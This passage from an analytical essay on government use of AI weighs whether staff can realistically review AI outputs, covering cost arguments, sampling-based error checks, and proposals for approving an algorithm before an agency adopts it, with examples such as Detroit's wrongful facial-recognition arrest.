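Agencies often buy AI because they are short of staff, so they are also short of reviewers. Rudolf Rojas, a US Department of Agriculture official, called a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts, but he was talking about AI agents for IT work. Will reports that he would let them run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework and had analysed its networks. Constant network monitoring can limit what an agent can reach, but it would not reveal a wrong amount in a benefits letter.

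Ajay Phogat, the customs adviser who favoured keeping people in the loop, compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, since the person who hands it over is still responsible for what happens. Rojas was talking about what his department can afford and Phogat about who is responsible for the result, so they could both be right. If so, an agency that can't afford to check all its AI outputs would have to use less AI or accept responsibility for the unchecked ones.

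Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies create dedicated oversight jobs and give the staff enough time and support to analyse and overturn AI decisions. They point out that systems bought for efficiency are meant to produce very large numbers of decisions, so the cost of review grows as the system is used more.

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks, researchers at the University of Leeds, think the problem is more fundamental than budgets. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, they contrast older, narrow systems with general-purpose AI, meaning language models that will attempt almost any task. A narrow system might give a risk score, and the official then adds facts that the system lacks. The system and the official do different jobs, so the official does not have to repeat the calculation. A language model that analyses a case file does the official's own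 job, so Relins and Birks think checking it properly means redoing the work.

They therefore argue that such a model saves labour only to the extent that people relax their checks. Suppose staff take 20 minutes to write each of 10,000 case summaries, or about 3,300 hours. If software writes the summaries and staff take 15 minutes to check each one properly, the work still takes 2,500 hours. If they spend two minutes on each, it takes only 333 hours, but two minutes is hardly enough time to read the file. Most of that saving comes from the 13 minutes of checking they skip on each summary.

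The argument is weaker where a check is much quicker than the original work. Confirming that a cited report exists takes less time than writing a paragraph about it, and that check might have helped Deloitte's client.

An agency could also reply that it does not need to check every output if the task is bounded. If a model assigns consultation replies to themes from a fixed list, the agency can estimate the error rate from a blind-labelled random sample and leave the other outputs unchecked if that rate is acceptable. Relins and Birks themselves say narrow AI has this advantage, because its developers define the task and what counts as correct before they build it.

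They reject the reply for language models, however narrow the product appears. They think the underlying model's safety problems carry over into any tool built on it, even if the model performs only one step. They want police forces to prefer narrow tools where these will do the job, and to pause the operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to test it for particular policing tasks.

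A model's general abilities reveal little about its performance on one task, and a new version may behave differently. But performance on a particular task can be measured, as the Department for Transport did in its blind test of a tool that runs on language models. Measurement is harder when there is no agreed standard for the output, such as an assessment of the danger to a child, because a sample of labels may mostly record the opinions of the people who wrote them. Measuring errors without correcting each one may also be tolerable for consultation replies but not for fraud accusations.

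### Deciding whether to use the system at all

Green cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit, which followed a false facial recognition match, as an example of an agency blaming its staff for an algorithm's error. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The department's leaders, not the detective, had decided to use the technology, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

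Under the alternative, which Green calls institutional oversight, agencies would need public approval before they adopt an algorithm. They would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, respects fundamental rights and is trustworthy, and provide evidence that it improves the decisions of any human reviewers.

This might have prevented several of the failures above. Poland's ministry would have had to defend a formula designed to produce fixed proportions, instead of keeping it secret until a court intervened. Australian officials would have had to explain publicly why they treated an annual average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Michigan would have had to test its fraud findings on a sample of claimants before accusing tens of thousands of them.

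Public approval would not necessarily prevent a harsh system, since voters and politicians may welcome one. The Dutch parliament, for example, had supported tough action against benefit fraud. The process would also take time and expertise that a small council may not have, and staff who use ChatGPT in secret would bypass it.

Approval before adoption also cannot catch faults that appear later. The wrong scores in Allegheny County came from database queries in the live system, so a careful study of the model would have missed them. Approval could expire after a fixed period, and renewal could require fresh samples and evidence that staff still catch errors.
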